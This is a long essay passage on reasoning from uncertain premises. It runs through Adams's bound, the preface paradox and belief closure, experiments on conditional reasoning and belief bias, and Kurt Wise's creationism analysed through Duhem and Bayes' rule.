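If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the probability that at least one premise is false, which is at most the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false.

If an argument has six premises, each with probability 0.95, their total uncertainty is 6 × 0.05 = 0.30, so the probability of its conclusion is at least 0.70. If each premise has probability 0.80, the total is 6 × 0.20 = 1.20. Because this total exceeds 1, the conclusion's probability could be as low as 0, even though someone might reasonably say she accepts each premise.

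| Premises | Least probability of the conclusion, by Adams's bound | Probability that all the premises are true, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6 at 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 20 at 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 6 at 0.80 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 100 at 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 |

The zeros in the middle column can actually occur. In a lottery with five tickets, each claim of the form "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.80, and the five claims cannot all be true. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state the general result that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the uncertainty of its conclusion can be as high as the sum of its premises' uncertainties, up to a maximum of 1.

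An argument is safer if it does not need all its premises to be true. In Adams and Levine's example, 629 of the 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 of them are Democrats would be rash, since one wrong answer could make this false. But "at least 600 are Democrats" is still true if as many as 29 of those 629 answers are wrong. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected number of mistakes among the 629 is 6.29, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.29 ÷ 30, or about 0.21, however the mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, the probability is far below one in a million.

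So even without independence, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.79. Assuming independence makes it almost certain, but that assumption doesn't follow from any rule of logic. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but its conclusion is probable only because of such an assumption. The book's author relies on the same assumption. If all her claims came from one archive, they could all be false together if the archive was forged, and the probability that all 100 are true could be as high as 0.99.

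Their bound applies to plain factual statements. For a conditional, people often have in mind how probable the second part is *given* the first, and the probabilities can then be multiplied. Suppose the shopper has a credence of 0.80 that it is wrong to cause an animal serious pain for a pleasant meal, and a credence of 0.80 that, given this, her shopping is wrong. Her credence that her shopping is wrong must be at least 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. In a longer chain, if each step has a probability given all the earlier ones, the product is the probability that every step holds, and nobody has to assume independence. (Joseph Carlsmith multiplies six premises about AI in this way.)

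The product is only a minimum for the conclusion, which may be true for other reasons. Even if animal pain matters very little, the shopper's purchases could be wrong because of farm pollution or the treatment of slaughterhouse workers. If she thinks there is an even chance of this in the remaining 0.36 of cases, her credence that her purchases are wrong should be 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of a long argument's premises and gets a small number has shown that the argument gives its conclusion little support. To show that the conclusion is improbable, he would also have to address the other ways it could be true.

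Hartry Field turned Adams's result into a bridge principle for credences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a person's credence in the conclusion ought to be at least the sum of her credences in the *n* premises, minus (*n* − 1). The "ought" has wide scope, so she can comply by changing any of these credences. For the author with 100 claims at 0.99, the minimum is zero, but people who grant two premises at 0.95 ought to have a credence of at least 0.9 in the conclusion, so they can't call it absurd. Whether a listener who grants six premises one at a time has a good excuse for doubting the conclusion depends on how confident she is of each.

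### Giving up closure for belief

MacFarlane would rather keep a strict duty to believe what follows from one's beliefs. He accepts that the author also has a duty to believe that some of her claims are mistaken, and that even a conscientious author therefore does something wrong whatever she believes.

In *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004), David Christensen argues that plain beliefs need be neither consistent nor closed under logical consequence, and that logic constrains people's credences through the laws of probability. Talbott (2005), in a review with the same title, retells an example from the book. Professor X is a historian who believes that every earlier book in his field contains errors. He also believes that his colleagues Y and Z check their facts more carefully than he does, and that readers will find errors even in their new books. X has just published a book himself, and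 he believes every statement in it. If his beliefs were closed, he would have to believe that his book, unlike theirs, has no errors.

Christensen then imagines a Society for Historical Exactitude, which gives a large cash prize to any history book in which nobody finds an error within a year. X would have to expect to win. He would even have to turn down a good offer on a used car, because he could soon afford the car of his dreams. The example is effective because it shows that acting on the belief would be plainly foolish.

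Defenders of closure ask what arguments are for if someone can believe the premises without being obliged to believe the conclusion. Christensen answers that an argument still constrains credences, since nobody should be less confident that its conclusion is true than that all its premises are true. Other philosophers defend coherence by describing bets that an incoherent person is sure to lose, but Christensen treats it as a standard for belief even when no bets are possible.

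Talbott finds the case against closure persuasive but thinks it also counts against Christensen's own standard, coherence. Coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so it too requires logical omniscience. By that standard, anyone who knows the definition of π should already be certain, or almost certain, of its trillionth digit. A sensible person who has not looked it up gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 0.1, and so falls short of Christensen's ideal.

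Talbott also imagines a psychologist, Amos, who accepts the evidence that even people with training in statistics have incoherent credences, but insists that his own are perfectly coherent. His confidence is as absurd as that of a historian who expects to win the prize. Yet a perfectly rational agent would have coherent credences, so the ideal of perfect rationality cannot explain what is wrong with Amos's confidence.

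Mathematicians face a practical version of the problem. A colleague found an error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles produced a new proof a year later. Talbott argues that Wiles should at first have been less confident of the theorem than of the premises of his new proof, because he might have made another mistake in the reasoning. Adams's bound doesn't account for this doubt because it assumes that the argument is valid. A reasoner who is unsure of that can add "this argument is valid" to her premises, though such a premise was no help to Achilles. With six premises at 0.95 and a credence of 0.95 that the argument is valid, the conclusion's minimum probability falls from 0.70 to 0.65.

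Christensen acknowledges that his standard is highly idealised, and he does not think a theory of rationality has to give useful advice. In Steinberger's terms, he offers an evaluation and not a directive. Talbott mentions a more modest possibility, that credences need to respect only the short and simple consequences of the laws of probability. Anyone who adopted this standard would have to say which consequences count, and why a series of simple steps does not add up to a requirement to respect the complex consequences too.

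Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran propose a weaker standard for plain beliefs. Roughly, a set of beliefs is acceptable if no alternative set is at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in some. Inconsistent beliefs can meet this standard. Dropping the admission in her preface would make the author's beliefs more accurate if the book were flawless but less accurate if it were not, so it is not a guaranteed improvement.

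### Keeping closure with stable beliefs

Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep closure without demanding certainty. On his theory, everything a person believes follows from one strongest belief, so her beliefs are closed. That strongest belief must be *stable*: her credence in it must be above one half, and must stay above one half if she learns anything consistent with it. (He also allows higher thresholds.)

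This blocks the lottery paradox. Suppose a ticket-holder's strongest belief rules out ticket 1 but leaves ticket 2 as a possible winner. If she then learned that one of the two had won, her credence in that belief would be at most one half, so the belief is not stable. The same holds for every pair of tickets, so she cannot believe that any particular ticket will lose.

The preface shows how little the theory can allow a person to believe. When there are finitely many possibilities, an uncertain belief is stable only if each possibility it allows is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes combined. Suppose the author distinguishes every combination of true and false among her 100 independent claims. The combination in which they are all true has a probability of 0.37, and the others together have 0.63, so she cannot believe that the book is free of errors. She cannot believe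 any single claim in it either. The strongest stable belief she can hold is that the 100 claims are not *all* false.

She can believe more if she asks a narrower question. If she considers only whether claim 17 is true, the two possibilities have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and she may believe the claim. She may also believe that the book contains an error, if that is the only question she considers. Closure holds within each question, but what she believes depends on which question she is considering. An opponent who got her to accept 100 claims one at a time could not then combine them and hold her to the result, because the combined question might leave her believing none of them.

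*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and compares it with a rival theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly that also connects plain belief with probability. The example of the 100 claims supports this criticism, because historians do not normally stop believing what they have written when they think about the whole book.

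### Harman's doubts about credences

Harman notes that accepting what one's beliefs imply can lead to quite improbable conclusions, but he does not think people could replace their beliefs with credences. Finite creatures can reason with probabilities only in special cases, because doing so in general can involve what he calls "an exponential explosion in memory and computation". A person needs 1,023 separate probabilities to describe how 10 claims may be true or false together if she assumes nothing about how they are related, and more than 10³⁰ for 100 claims.

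His own method, which weighs explanation against changing as little as possible, works on plain beliefs. In *Change in View* he allows that some are stronger than others, but suggests this may only mean they are harder to give up.

Such a ranking is easier to store than a table of probabilities, but it may not reflect how doubt builds up across claims. If the author's 100 claims are equally entrenched, Gärdenfors's rules for entrenchment make their conjunction exactly as entrenched as any one of them, and the same would hold for a million claims. Harman is not bound by those rules, but he still needs to explain why a long argument deserves more suspicion than a short one.

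Adams's bound provides one that is easy to calculate. It requires only the uncertainty of each premise, however the premises are related, and the only calculation is addition. Even a person who could never store 10³⁰ probabilities can estimate six uncertainties and add them up.

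## Laboratory experiments on "if … then" reasoning

Adams's bound helps someone who is unsure of her premises. Psychologists who study deduction usually try to remove that uncertainty. They supply the premises, tell participants to assume these are true, and ask whether a conclusion follows. Most participants are students with no training in logic.

The simplest experiments use sentences that nobody has an opinion about, such as "if a card has a T on it, it also has a 7". A second premise affirms or denies one half of the sentence, so four inferences are possible. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* reports how often people typically draw them.

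| Inference | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? | People who draw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | there is a T | there is a 7 | yes | about 100% |
| Modus tollens | there is no 7 | there is no T | yes | about 60% |
| Affirming the consequent | there is a 7 | there is a T | no | about 75% |
| Denying the antecedent | there is no T | there is no 7 | no | about 55% |

Affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent are fallacies, because a card without a T can still have a 7. People may commit them because they take "if" to mean "if and only if", as speakers often intend. A child who hears "if you tidy your room, you can go out" rightly supposes that she can't go out if she doesn't tidy it.

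Acceptance rates vary between experiments. Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, cite a 1993 review in which 89 to 100 per cent of adults accepted modus ponens and 41 to 81 per cent accepted modus tollens. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, the rates were 94 per cent for modus ponens and 59 per cent for modus tollens.

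So when an opponent argues from A and "if A then B" to B, almost everyone can see that B follows. Far fewer people see that anyone who accepts "if A then B" but rejects B must also reject A. Someone can therefore reject a conclusion without noticing that she must also reject one of the premises.

### Suppressing modus ponens

People apply even modus ponens less reliably when the sentences are about ordinary life. In *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, Byrne (1989) divided students into three groups. All three read that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she does have an essay to finish. The second group also read that if she has a textbook to read, she will study late there. The third group's additional sentence was that if the library stays open, she will study late there. According to *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression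 Task* (2020), participants had to choose what necessarily followed: that she will study late, that she will not, or that she may or may not.

Nearly everyone in the first two groups concluded that she would study late, but only 38 per cent of the third group did. The third group was also less likely to use modus tollens, which here means inferring from her not studying late that she had no essay. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) gives the group's rate for this inference as 33 per cent.

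In classical logic, an extra premise can never make a valid argument invalid, so by that standard most of the third group made a mistake. But the sentence about the library reminds people that it might be closed, and they may then doubt that having an essay is enough to get her there. The sentence about the textbook has the same grammatical form but doesn't have this effect, so people must be drawing on what they know about libraries. The textbook sentence instead makes the two fallacies less common. Once people have thought of another reason for her to be in the library, fewer conclude from her being there that she has an essay.

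Cariani and Rips pooled earlier experiments and found that typically about half the participants still accept modus ponens after reading a premise like the one about the library staying open. They included only experiments that asked what followed, not how confident people were, so caution about a prediction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They propose that a conditional is true if its second part holds in every situation under discussion in which its first part holds. Mentioning the opening hours brings new situations into the discussion, including some in which the woman has an essay but the library is closed, so the first conditional is no longer true. On this account, participants refuse the conclusion because they have stopped accepting one of the premises, not because they reject modus ponens.

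The shopper might do the same. She may accept that if it is wrong to cause animals pain for a pleasant meal, then her shopping is wrong. If she then hears that her supermarket orders the same amount of meat whatever she buys, she may come to think the conditional is false. She would not be contradicting herself, although an opponent may feel that she has gone back on her word.

Later experiments have found suppression in other settings. *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* tested conditionals about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Participants drew the modus ponens inference 86 per cent of the time when they read such a conditional by itself, but only 49 per cent when it came in a story that contained counterexamples. *New research on factual and counterfactual conditionals* (2020) summarises work in which Orlando Espino and Ruth Byrne found suppression with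 sentences about watering plants and the sun shining. According to *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025), the examples people know affect their conditional reasoning even in mathematics. Many of these experiments are small (the story experiment compared groups of 21 and 22), so their agreement is stronger evidence for suppression than any single result.

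### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Experiments on *belief bias* vary whether people already believe an argument's conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion about two classes of things from two premises. For example, if no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, then some addictive things are not cigarettes, which people already believe. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout leaves the argument valid, but the conclusion becomes that some cigarettes are not addictive.

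The invalid arguments kept the same premises but swapped the terms in the conclusion. If no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette.

A separate group of 32 people had rated the conclusions' believability from 1 to 7, giving the believable ones about 6 and the unbelievable ones about 3. In the first experiment, 24 students read short passages, written like current-affairs articles, that each included the two premises. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how many said "yes" in this experiment and the next two.

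| Argument | Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| valid | unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| invalid | believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| invalid | unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Participants accepted more valid than invalid conclusions, so logic influenced them, but belief influenced them at least as much, especially when the argument was invalid. When the logically correct answer conflicted with their beliefs, only 27 per cent of answers in the first experiment were correct. The second experiment varied the order of the terms and gave one group the premises without a passage. The third told participants more firmly to use only the information given. The share of correct answers on these conflict problems rose but stayed below half.

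The shopper's argument belongs in the table's second row, since it is valid and she finds its conclusion unbelievable. But the participants had an easier task than she did, because they only had to say whether the conclusion followed. They could say "yes" without accepting that some cigarettes are harmless. G. E. Moore would have said "yes" to the sceptic's argument and then denied a premise. Participants who said "no" because cigarettes are obviously addictive had a good reason to doubt the premises, but they treated it as a reason to doubt the inference.

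In some of the experiments, participants thought aloud. On the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, 70 per cent of those who worked from the premises to the conclusion accepted it, compared with 30 per cent of those who talked only about the conclusion. The third experiment gave everyone two such arguments. Of the 16 people who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected that argument, 8 accepted the other, so the participants did not simply divide into logical and illogical people.

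Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, compare two explanations for why belief matters more when the argument is invalid. People may look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe it. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and accept a believable one as long as the premises don't rule it out. The thinking-aloud records give the first explanation little support. Participants talked only about the conclusion in 43 per cent of the problems with believable conclusions and in 38 per cent of the others, and Evans and colleagues considered this difference too small to account for the result.

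Belief bias has held up well, though psychologists disagree about what it consists of. In one experiment in *Debiasing by instruction*, it persisted even though the instructions explained logical necessity at greater length. *Necessity, possibility and belief* added neutral conclusions for comparison and found that people had a marked tendency to reject unbelievable ones. For unwelcome conclusions, this tendency matters more than the other half of the bias, the tendency to accept believable conclusions.

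People who say "yes" more often when a conclusion is believable may be worse at judging those arguments, or just readier to say "yes". The largest test of this, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), reanalysed data from 22 experiments with 993 participants. It found no general effect of believability on people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, although it may affect some people. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) removed the influence of readiness to say "yes" by showing two syllogisms side by side and asking which was valid. Two experiments of this kind found no belief bias. People may therefore be able to judge an argument for an unwelcome conclusion quite well, but still demand more of it before they accept it.

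### Which belief people give up

Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, asked people to repair a conflict among their beliefs, which none of the experiments above did. They gave students a conditional, a fact and the conclusion that follows from them, and then told them that the conclusion was false. In one example, a photography club admits non-students if it both gets money from student fees and charges dues. The club does both, but its by-laws turn out to exclude non-students. Participants could decide that the conditional was wrong, or that the club does not really get the money or charge the dues.

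In the first experiment, 120 students chose among ready-made ways of restoring consistency. Some problems were about ruins on an alien planet, and others used only letters and nonsense words. The students kept the conditional and gave up the plain fact in only about 22 per cent of their choices. In the rest they rejected the conditional, and in about half of those they also marked the fact as uncertain. They kept the conditional less often in the alien problems than in those with letters. In a later experiment with everyday content, including the photography club, people gave up the conditional in 82 per cent of their choices.

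Gärdenfors had suggested that people should generally give up single facts before laws, but these students preferred to keep the facts. This result doesn't contradict AGM, which lets each agent rank her beliefs as she likes. Elio and Pelletier add that the students' preference is reasonable for anyone who thinks of a regularity as a summary of observations, since a summary has to change when the observations don't fit it.

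The students departed further from the idea that people should change their beliefs as little as possible. A second experiment let them mark both the conditional and the fact as uncertain. When new information contradicted a conclusion drawn by modus tollens, 44 per cent marked both, although giving up either one would have been enough. In other problems, the new information ruled out some combinations of facts but left more than one possible. Participants often preferred to call each fact uncertain, which discarded what they had learned about how the facts were connected. Their choices matched none of the four formal definitions of minimal change that Elio and Pelletier tested.

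The students did keep track of which beliefs depended on which. Some problems had a chain: c; if c then h; if h then m. When students learned that h was false, they could consistently have gone on believing m, but in 81 per cent of cases they marked it as uncertain. It made no difference whether the experimenters had listed m among the initial beliefs. This fits a belief base better than a closed set, because m was only a consequence of the other sentences, like Bob's belief about Ms Smith's vote.

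Later experiments showed that the preference for dropping conditionals is far from universal. When participants could doubt the conditional without rejecting it, most did so, and the more certain they had been of it, the less willing they were to give it up. People also tend to keep familiar generalisations, such as "all lions are mammals". Elio found that people differ in how readily they give up causal claims, promises and definitions when faced with contrary evidence, even when all three take the form "if … then". Entrenchment therefore seems to depend more on what a sentence is about and how sure people are of it than on its form.

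That makes it hard to predict what the shopper will do. Her belief that it is wrong to cause animals pain for a pleasant meal is a general principle, unlike a report about one club's finances. She may hold this principle more firmly than the conditional about supermarkets, or she may have adopted it only recently.

### Whether these are mistakes

Philip Johnson-Laird, Byrne and their colleagues hold that people reason by imagining possibilities, which they call *mental models*. Someone who reads the sentence about the cards first imagines a card with a T and a 7, and leaves other cards for later. This first model is enough for modus ponens, but modus tollens requires thinking of a card with neither a T nor a 7. On this theory, people who miss modus tollens make a mistake, because they overlook a possibility. It is harder to fault the third group in Byrne's experiment, who considered more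 possibilities when they thought of the library closing.

Lance Rips had offered a rival theory, in which people apply general rules of inference to the sentences. The simplest version of it has trouble explaining suppression, because the sentences about the textbook and the library have the same form. Belief bias, however, is a problem for the theory of mental models. Evans and colleagues pointed out that in the version current in 1983, people reason only from the premises towards a conclusion, whereas many participants clearly started from the conclusion. Supporters can reply that people search less carefully for counterexamples to a conclusion they like. That should make people worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable, but Trippas and colleagues found no general loss of that kind. In *Reasoning about possibilities*, defenders of the theory maintain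 that they know of no crucial experiment on reasoning about what is possible or necessary that goes against it.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater think that psychologists have judged people by the wrong standard. Premises in everyday life are uncertain, and on their view people take "if p then q" to mean roughly that q is probable given p. Suppose a student has an essay to write on 80 of 100 evenings. She studies late on 72 of those 80 evenings and on 8 of the other 20. The probability that she studies late when she has an essay is 72/80, or 90 per cent. She goes home early on 20 evenings and has no essay on 12 of them, so the probability that she has no essay when she goes home early is only 60 per cent. A person who accepted modus ponens more readily than modus tollens would be following these probabilities.

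On this account, most of the deviations are not mistakes. News that the library may be closed makes it less probable that the student will study late, so people should be less willing to conclude that she will. There is also some justification for rejecting a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, because by Adams's bound, people who find the conclusion improbable cannot coherently be confident of both premises.

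This explanation helps much less with the invalid arguments. About two-thirds of the participants in two of the 1983 experiments, and 92 per cent in the other, said that a believable conclusion followed when it did not, and doubting the premises cannot make an invalid argument valid. Participants may have been judging whether the conclusion was probable given everything they knew, although the instructions in the third experiment explicitly told them to use only the information in the passage. Elio and Pelletier's students are also hard to explain this way, because a good probabilistic reasoner would remember how two uncertain facts were connected. Discarding the connection does save memory, however, and memory was part of Harman's worry about reasoning with probabilities.

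According to a third family of theories, people think in two ways. One is quick and relies on what they already believe, and the other is slow and can follow an argument. On this view, belief bias is a mistake that people could often correct with more effort. These theories also explain why the same person may accept one valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion and reject another, since either way of thinking can determine the answer.

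But the division into fast belief and slow logic looks too simple. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, participants judged whether a conclusion was valid on half the trials and whether it was believable on the other half. If logic were always slow, it should hardly affect quick judgements of believability. Yet earlier experiments with modus ponens had found that when validity and believability conflicted, judgements of believability suffered more than judgements of validity. The paper argues that people process logic and belief at the same time, and that which one interferes more depends on how difficult the argument is. People seem to see the simplest consequences without effort, even when they aren't asked to look for them.

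### Premises without a stake

Participants in these experiments accept premises because an experimenter tells them to, which Elio and Pelletier acknowledge is not the same as believing them. Nobody had lived by the rule about photography clubs or told friends that it was true. The students also had to accept the new fact, because every answer on offer included it, so they could not decide that the by-laws were out of date. Elio and Pelletier cite considerable evidence that outside such tasks people often reject, ignore or reinterpret information that conflicts with their beliefs. Because participants could not do this with the new fact, the experiments cannot show how often people reason as in Makinson's screened revision, where an agent ignores whatever conflicts with her core beliefs.

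The participants in the belief-bias experiments did bring their own beliefs, but these were about police dogs, vitamin tablets and millionaires. Belief evidently affects how people judge arguments even when the conclusion hardly matters to them. It may have more or less influence when the conclusion does matter. A person with something to lose may look harder for a reason to reject the argument, or she may check it more carefully because a mistake would do her more harm. Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, moved from syllogisms to arguments about politics, where more people have a side. But a participant can still call a political argument good and carry on as before, whereas the shopper, if she accepts her conclusion, has to buy different food or go on doing what she believes is wrong.

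## Religious belief: a creationist geologist and a failed prophecy

Kurt Wise had far more at stake than the students in those experiments. As a boy he dreamed of earning a doctorate at Harvard and teaching science, and he also believed the Bible. In high school he decided that he could not believe both the Bible and evolution, and that rejecting evolution would end his hopes of a career in science. He still went on to earn a doctorate in geology at Harvard under the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. He is a young-earth creationist, who believes that God made the world in six ordinary days a few thousand years ago. He tells his story in Ashton's *In Six Days* (2001), a collection of essays by scientists who share this belief.

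### Wise and the scissors

In the eighth grade, Wise made a science-fair project about evolution and realised that he could not reconcile evolution with the first chapter of Genesis. He tried supposing that each day of creation had lasted millions of years. This removed most of the conflict, but the order of events still did not match, because Genesis puts the earth before the sun and plants before sea creatures, and he had learned the reverse. Like the shopper, he tried to stop thinking about the problem, but it bothered him for the next couple of years.

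One night in his second year of high school, he took a new Bible and a pair of scissors to bed and began, by flashlight, to cut out every verse he would have to give up if evolution were true. This took weeks or months. He could see early on how it would end, and he kept going partly because he dreaded the decision that would follow. One of the last verses he cut was a warning that God will punish anyone who takes words away from the book. Although he had left the margins of the pages whole, he could not pick the Bible up with two fingers without tearing it in two. He concluded that either scripture was true and evolution was wrong, or evolution was true and he must throw the Bible away, and he chose scripture.

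His reasoning was a modus tollens:

- If evolution is true, scripture is false.
- Scripture is true.
- So evolution is false.

A classmate who was surer of evolution than of scripture could have accepted the first line and used modus ponens to reach the opposite conclusion. Probably few people have traced the consequences of a belief as carefully as Wise, who went through the whole Bible verse by verse to find out what he would have to give up if he accepted evolution.

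Since logic did not settle which belief to keep, he relied on how entrenched each one was. He writes that he had come to know Jesus Christ as "a real friend" some seven years earlier, and that he knew him through the Bible, so he could reject neither Jesus nor the Bible.

At the time Wise also believed that anyone who rejected evolution had to reject all of science, so he thought he was giving up his career. Within a few weeks he began to doubt this second conditional, and he went on to study geophysics at the University of Chicago and then geology at Harvard. He was willing to give up a conditional that had a painful consequence, but he kept the one that set evolution against scripture.

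Many of his fellow Christians give that one up instead. In Bible Gateway's comparison of two Christian scientists, Darrel Falk thinks the creation story was never meant to answer detailed questions about biology, so evolution does not make it false, while Todd Wood, a creationist, thinks it does address those questions. Steven Ball (2023) writes in his *Review of and Response to "Faith, Form and Time"* that he respects Wise's faith and intellect but disagrees with him profoundly. Critics like Falk ask Wise to reconsider what scripture commits him to while continuing to trust it.

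Wise answers that an old earth contradicts much of the first eleven chapters of Genesis, including the order of creation, the absence of death among higher animals before Adam and Eve sinned, and the worldwide flood. He thinks every Christian doctrine rests on those chapters. For example, if animals were dying for millions of years before people existed, he can no longer trace all natural evil to human sin. Christians who accept evolution must explain such evil another way or leave it unexplained.

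### Admitting the evidence and keeping the belief

Wise ends his essay with something he told his professors in college. He said that if "all the evidence in the universe turned against creationism", he would readily admit it but would not change his mind, because scripture "seems to indicate" that creationism is true. In a note to this passage, the book's editors say that Christianity is not a blind faith.

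The biologist Richard Dawkins discusses the passage in an opinion piece for the Council for Democratic and Secular Humanism (2001). He credits Wise with more honesty than most creationists. Someone had claimed to find human bones in coal deposits far older than humanity, which would have been a disaster for the theory of evolution. Wise examined the supposed bones and reported that they were lumps of iron mineral. But Dawkins cannot imagine a mind capable of what he calls "doublethink", and he says that Wise would "deny the evidence" if it contradicted scripture.

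That last phrase is not quite fair, because Wise said he would admit the evidence. He distinguishes between what the evidence supports and what is true, as does Todd Wood. GeoChristian's *A young-Earth biologist's perspective on evolution* (2009) quotes Wood telling creationist students that there are "gobs and gobs" of evidence for evolution and that nobody is conspiring to hide the truth. In the experiments on belief bias, people who disliked a conclusion often wrongly said that it did not follow, whereas Wood rates the case for evolution highly and still rejects its conclusion.

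Dawkins wonders whether childhood indoctrination could explain Wise. He infers that there is no sensible limit to what people can believe against the evidence, and adds that arguing for evolution may be a waste of time if enough people are like Wise. One man's testimony doesn't show how many there are. The Christian scientist in Peaceful Science's *Confessing Scientist* is more sympathetic. He is angry about the lies he heard in defence of an "anti-evolution worldview", but thinks that scientists who reject evolution often accept their colleagues' ridicule out of sincere obedience to God. He and Dawkins could agree about everything Wise did and still disagree about whether obedience is a good reason to believe something.

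The weakest point in Wise's statement may be the word "seems". His inference from the truth of scripture to a young earth depends on his own reading of Genesis, which could be wrong. Someone can be certain that God does not lie and less certain of what Genesis means. Overwhelming evidence of an old earth would give such a person a reason to change her reading without trusting God any less.

### Which belief takes the blame

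The physicist Pierre Duhem described this situation in science. To predict something an experimenter can check, a theory usually needs *auxiliary hypotheses*, which are side assumptions about, for example, how a telescope works. If a prediction entailed by the theory and these assumptions fails, at least one of them is false, but the experiment does not show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs about the world. Imre Lakatos described a scientific theory as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists change first.

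Protecting a theory in this way can be good science. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) gives two examples from astronomy. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the difference, and a year later astronomers found that planet, Neptune. Le Verrier then proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it did not exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's explained the orbit without an extra planet.

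Theologians have also changed their side assumptions first. In the late eighteenth century, James Hutton found rocks at Siccar Point in Scotland whose history was too complicated for a single flood to explain. According to *The evolution of creationism*, mainstream theologians at the time were willing to treat the six days of creation as an allegory but were more reluctant to give up the worldwide flood.

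Duhem's argument leaves open how much to lower one's credence in each belief. Gershman answers this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence. Suppose a creationist has a credence of 0.9 that the earth is young and, regardless of the earth's age, a credence of 0.6 that a certain method of dating rocks is reliable. If both beliefs are true, the method will not give a rock an age of many millions of years. She uses the method on a rock and gets an age of many millions of years.

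| Combination | Credence before the test | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|
| The earth is young and the method is reliable | 0.54 | 0 |
| The earth is young and the method is unreliable | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| The earth is old and the method is reliable | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| The earth is old and the method is unreliable | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The test rules out the first row. The other three add up to 0.46, and dividing each of them by 0.46 gives the last column. With *h* for the central belief, *a* for the auxiliary hypothesis and *d* for the result of the test, the formula is:

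P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) ÷ (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)) = 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.78

Her credence that the earth is young falls from 0.90 to 0.78, and her credence that the method is reliable falls from 0.60 to 0.13. She loses much more confidence in the belief she was less sure of, and she does so without deceiving herself or ignoring any evidence. If another person starts with a credence of 0.60 that the earth is young and 0.90 that the method is reliable, the same result raises his credence that the earth is old from 0.40 to 0.87.

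This defence becomes harder to sustain each time she uses it. Suppose she tries three more methods, trusts each as much as she trusted the first, and thinks they would fail for unrelated reasons. If they all give old ages, her credence in a young earth falls to 0.59, then 0.37, then 0.19. She can avoid this only if one assumption explains all the old ages. Flood geology, which attributes most of the world's sedimentary rock to Noah's flood, is an attempt to explain a great deal of evidence with one event, but that event has to be extraordinary. As Donald Wise (1998), a critic who happens to share Kurt Wise's surname, describes the theory in *Creationism's geologic time scale*, sediment settled on the ocean floor during the flood 80 million times as fast as it does now. Most people would give such an assumption a very low probability, but someone who already believes in the flood because of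 the Bible would not.

The calculation also assumes that an unreliable method would certainly give an age of many millions of years. A method that merely makes mistakes could have given almost any age. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of giving such an old age, the result would reduce her credence in a young earth from 0.90 to 0.36. So saying that something must have gone wrong with the measurement protects a theory very little. An auxiliary hypothesis protects it much better if it predicts the awkward result, as the hypothesis of another planet, Neptune, did for the orbit of Uranus.

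Gershman argues that people tend to think of explanations that make the facts nearly certain. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. He argues that people can hold on to a belief against the evidence without wanting to protect it, but he does not claim to show that they ought to reason this way.

Under this formula, enough contrary evidence would overturn any belief held with a credence below 1. But if her credence in a young earth were exactly 1, it would stay at 1 after every test, unless she was also certain that the methods were reliable. Wise's remark about all the evidence in the universe describes such a belief. Bayes' rule can explain why someone with that belief distrusts the dating of rocks, but not how he became certain.

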